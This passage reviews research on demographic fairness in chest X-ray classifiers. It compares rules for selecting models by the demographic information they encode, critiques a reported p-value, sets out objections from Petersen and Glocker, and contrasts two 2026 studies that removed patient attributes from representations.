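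Selecting the model that encoded the least demographic information worked best. To measure this, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, race or sex from its representation. The models for which this classifier performed worst had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. When the researchers instead selected the model with the smallest gap in Boston for each method, DANN had the smallest average gap at the other hospitals.

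One plausible reason is that a network that can recognise older patients may learn how common a disease is among older patients in Boston, and that figure may be wrong elsewhere. The proof by Jones and colleagues against removing group information applies only when training and test patients come from the same source, so it does not conflict with the result. In Boston, networks that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for "no finding" and age and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

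The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p = 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between choosing by lowest attribute accuracy and choosing by smallest gap. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results could not give a value below about 10⁻²⁴, even if every result in one set beat every result in the other. The test was probably run on the 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule, in which case drawing more bootstrap samples would shrink the p-value. If so, the reported value means that a random average for the attribute rule beat one for the smallest-gap rule about 76% of the time. For the version of the attribute rule that uses AUC instead of accuracy, the figure is about 59%. These results favour the attribute rules, but not overwhelmingly.

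The comparison also judged the chosen models only by their gaps. A model with an AUC almost 5% below the best could have a smaller gap because it performs worse for both groups (levelling down).

### Objections to removing demographic information

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that hiding the attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If a representation contains no information about a patient's group, the model must flag the same share of patients in every group. When disease rates differ, this forces it to make mistakes:

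error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in disease rates

In MIMIC-CXR, the share of images labelled "no finding" differs by 40 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. If a model's predictions were independent of age, its error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 40 percentage points, for example 20% in each.

Hiding the attribute only among patients with the same diagnosis, as CDANN tries to do, avoids this problem, but it conflicts with calibration and can erase real differences in severity. If sick patients in one group are usually at a later stage of disease, the network can make the groups look alike only by giving the same representation to patients who are not equally ill. Petersen and colleagues add that a representation can hide the attribute on one dataset and reveal it on another, so hiding it at the original hospital does not guarantee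 that it will stay hidden at a new one.

These arguments are strongest against removing all demographic information. Yang and colleagues took a milder step, choosing the model with the least demographic information among those that still performed well. Petersen and colleagues accept that limiting unnecessary information may help.

Glocker and colleagues also object that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Suppose a network sorts coloured shapes by colour. Another classifier might be able to tell circles from crosses using the same features, even though shape has no effect on the sorting. A rule that rejects every network with readable demographic information could therefore reject harmless ones.

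*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes training versions of a model that encode the attribute more or less strongly, then measuring whether fairness changes with the encoding. If fairness doesn't change, removing the attribute is unlikely to improve it. Yang and colleagues also found correlations between encoding and fairness, but their models differed in learning rate and other settings too, which could affect both.

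Two 2026 studies removed the information directly and reached different results. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used frozen pretrained networks and 230,697 X-rays from Boston. They subtracted the part of each representation that a linear model could predict from a patient attribute, then retrained a simple classifier to detect ten findings.

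| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Loss of AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most strongly, but the classifiers hardly used it. Removing information about race narrowed the average AUC gap between four racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened the gap to 0.079, because the classifiers lost useful information. A limited check on Stanford data gave similar results for race. However, the groups' average AUCs were already close, between 0.752 and 0.767, so much of the 0.071 gap may come from chance differences in small groups, which no removal method could correct. A more flexible classifier could still recover sex and race after the removal.

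By contrast, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found some benefit from erasing the information in CheXpert image representations that a linear classifier could use to identify age, sex and race. Differences in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank.

The choice of attribute may explain part of the disagreement. Age is linked to many chest diseases, and Kim and colleagues found that removing it lowered AUC by 0.012, eight times as much as removing race. The measure probably matters too. Kim and colleagues compared AUC between age groups and found that removing age together with the two heart conditions did not shrink the gaps overall, whereas Askari and Golnari measured error rates at a cut-off. Neither team chose models at one hospital and compared their gaps at another, so neither directly tested Yang and colleagues' selection rule.
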